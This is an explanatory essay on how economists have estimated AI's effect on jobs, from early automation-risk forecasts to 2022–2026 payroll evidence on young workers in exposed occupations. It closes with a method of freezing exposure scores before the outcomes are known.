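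In the full model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI follows past patterns. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the large gains come only once the vast majority of weak links have been automated.

### Early forecasts of jobs at risk

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of American employment was in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. With the help of machine-learning researchers, they judged by hand whether each of 70 occupations could be automated. They then used an algorithm to extend those judgments to 702 occupations, based on O\*NET's ratings of requirements such as dexterity, originality and persuasion.

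American employment has grown since then. That doesn't refute the 47%, because Frey and Osborne estimated what machines could do, not how many jobs employers would cut. But they didn't specify an outcome that would have proved them wrong, so the figure is hard to test.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn revised the estimate in 2016 using a survey in which individual workers described their tasks. They estimated that 9% of jobs were at high risk across 21 OECD countries, with about the same share in the United States. Many people in supposedly high-risk occupations also did tasks that were difficult to automate, such as dealing with customers or working in groups.

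The cutoff for high risk, a probability of 70%, makes this difference larger. Suppose half the workers in an occupation have a risk of 90% and half have a risk of 60%. The average is 75%, so an analyst who scores occupations counts everyone as high-risk, while one who scores individuals counts only half. The revision improved the measurement, but neither it nor the original tested the estimates against later employment.

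In a 2020 paper, Webb tested exposure scores against employment and pay. He measured exposure by comparing the wording of patents with O\*NET's task descriptions, and tried the method on software and industrial robots before applying it to AI. Between 1980 and 2010, jobs more exposed to either technology lost employment and pay relative to less exposed jobs. This is some of the best evidence that exposure scores can identify vulnerable work. However, O\*NET didn't exist in 1980. Its descriptions were written after much of the automation had happened, so they could be missing tasks that software had already eliminated.

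Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic cite a prominent study that classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to being moved abroad. A decade later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth. They also note that the government's occupational projections have been right about direction but have added little to a simple extrapolation of past trends. An exposure score should at least predict employment better than that extrapolation does.

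### Employment in exposed jobs since 2022

Massenkoff and McCrory used Claude's records to measure workers' "observed exposure" to AI. They compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among the 30% who have no observed exposure. The gap has barely changed since the release of ChatGPT. The test could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would have revealed a white-collar recession that doubled unemployment in the exposed group from 3% to 6%, but it could easily have missed an increase of half a point.

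They did find signs of slower hiring. Among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting new jobs in the most exposed occupations has been 14% lower on average since ChatGPT's release than it was in 2022. The result is only just statistically significant, and workers over 25 show no such fall. A change like this can be absent from unemployment figures because a graduate who has never had a job has no previous occupation to record, and may return to education instead of looking for work.

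The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper divides occupations into fifths by exposure, using GPT-4's ratings from 2023.

| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
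|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth | +4% |
| Ages 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |

Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. It comes mainly from reduced hiring, not more people leaving. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses.

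The 19% is the gap between young people's employment in exposed and less exposed occupations, not the share of their jobs that have disappeared. If each group employed 100 young people and ten moved from exposed to less exposed occupations, the groups would employ 90 and 110, a gap of 18%, even though nobody had lost a job. In the ADP sample, total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by about 2% while it grew in every older group, so the 19% probably reflects both some reallocation and some lost opportunities.

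The lack of a gap among older workers is also weaker evidence than it looks. People pass through the 22 to 25 age group in four years, so a fall in hiring shrinks it quickly. Most workers in their forties already have jobs, so the same fall would take much longer to reduce their numbers.

Critics responded immediately to the first version of the study in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). One reason for doubt is that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising before ChatGPT existed, as Frank and colleagues found. Interest rates could explain much of what followed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they control for exposure to rate increases or exclude technology firms.

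They also concede that the gap shrinks when they allow for the education each occupation requires, though this could be because AI affects educated work most. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) adds that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. They present all their results as descriptions, not estimates of AI's effect.

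The slowdown in hiring young people for exposed jobs appears to be real, since both payroll records and a separate household survey show it. The evidence that AI caused it is suggestive but much weaker.

### When exposure is measured too late

An analyst who measures exposure after employers have adapted can get the wrong answer even from accurate employment data. In the table of three invented occupations, employers of clerks hand most of the exposed tasks to AI and cut a fifth of the jobs, so the remaining clerks do mostly unexposed work.

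| Occupation | Exposure before adoption | Exposure after adoption | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 60% | 5% | −20% |
| Analysts | 40% | 30% | −10% |
| Carers | 10% | 10% | 0% |

With the earlier scores, a straight line fitted to the three occupations shows employment falling by about 4 percentage points for every ten points of exposure. With the later scores, employment appears to rise by about 1.4 points for every ten. The clerks' later exposure score is low because AI took over their tasks, so the analyst who used it would mistakenly conclude that AI protects jobs.

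Records of AI use can create a similar error. When an occupation shrinks, its workers have fewer conversations with chatbots in total, and some of its tasks may fall below the threshold for observed exposure. The occupation then looks less exposed because it has lost jobs. Occupations that disappear completely cause the worst problem, since they drop out of the comparison along with all the jobs they lost.

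Brynjolfsson and colleagues largely avoid this problem in their main result, because the ratings they use date from early 2023, before most employers had changed much. They also find that the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks instead of working with it. That finding relies on records of how people use Claude, and the main version of that analysis uses the March 2025 release, more than two years into the period they study. If employers had already cut their junior programmers by then, the records would show how the remaining, more senior programmers used Claude. Massenkoff and McCrory's test has the same weakness, since it uses later records of use to explain changes since 2022.

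### Freezing the scores before the outcome

The remedy is to set the scores and weights before employers adopt the technology, then compare them with what happens afterward. For generative AI, the task descriptions should come from surveys done before November 2022, even if O\*NET published the results later.

The raters also must not know the outcome. A language model trained in 2026 has probably read about layoffs among junior programmers and may rate programming as highly exposed for that reason. Its scores would then match the employment figures without being predictions. An analyst testing the period since 2022 should therefore use ratings saved at the time.

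She can then estimate how much the scores add to the existing trend:

later change in employment = a + b × frozen exposure + c × earlier change in employment

If b is close to zero, exposure adds nothing to an extrapolation of each occupation's own trend. If b is clearly negative, more exposed occupations lost jobs relative to those trends. She should run the same test on the years before the technology arrived, for instance by checking whether the 2023 ratings "predict" employment changes from 2018 to 2022. If they do, something other than generative AI is affecting the same occupations.

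The analyst should also follow the people who were in each occupation at the start separately from the new entrants who would once have joined it. When AT&T automated its telephone exchanges, existing operators suffered, while young women who came of age later found other work. A test on total employment could have missed both outcomes.

Frozen scores eventually go out of date too. The 2023 ratings describe a chatbot, so they can't be used to predict the effects of agents that browse the web and operate office software. She can freeze a new set of scores every year or two and test each set only on the period after its date. The 2023 ratings can be tested on employment from 2023 onward, and Mouchel and colleagues' November 2026 ratings on employment from 2027 onward.

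The same approach works for output, with exposure weighted by cost. National productivity is only one figure a year, and interest rates, investment and trade all affect it, so comparing industries is more informative. If productivity doesn't grow faster in the industries with higher frozen scores, the savings may be smaller than the raters assumed, employers may have been slow to adopt AI, or people may be spending the time they save on work of little value. The before-and-after records of working time that Gans recommends would help distinguish these explanations.
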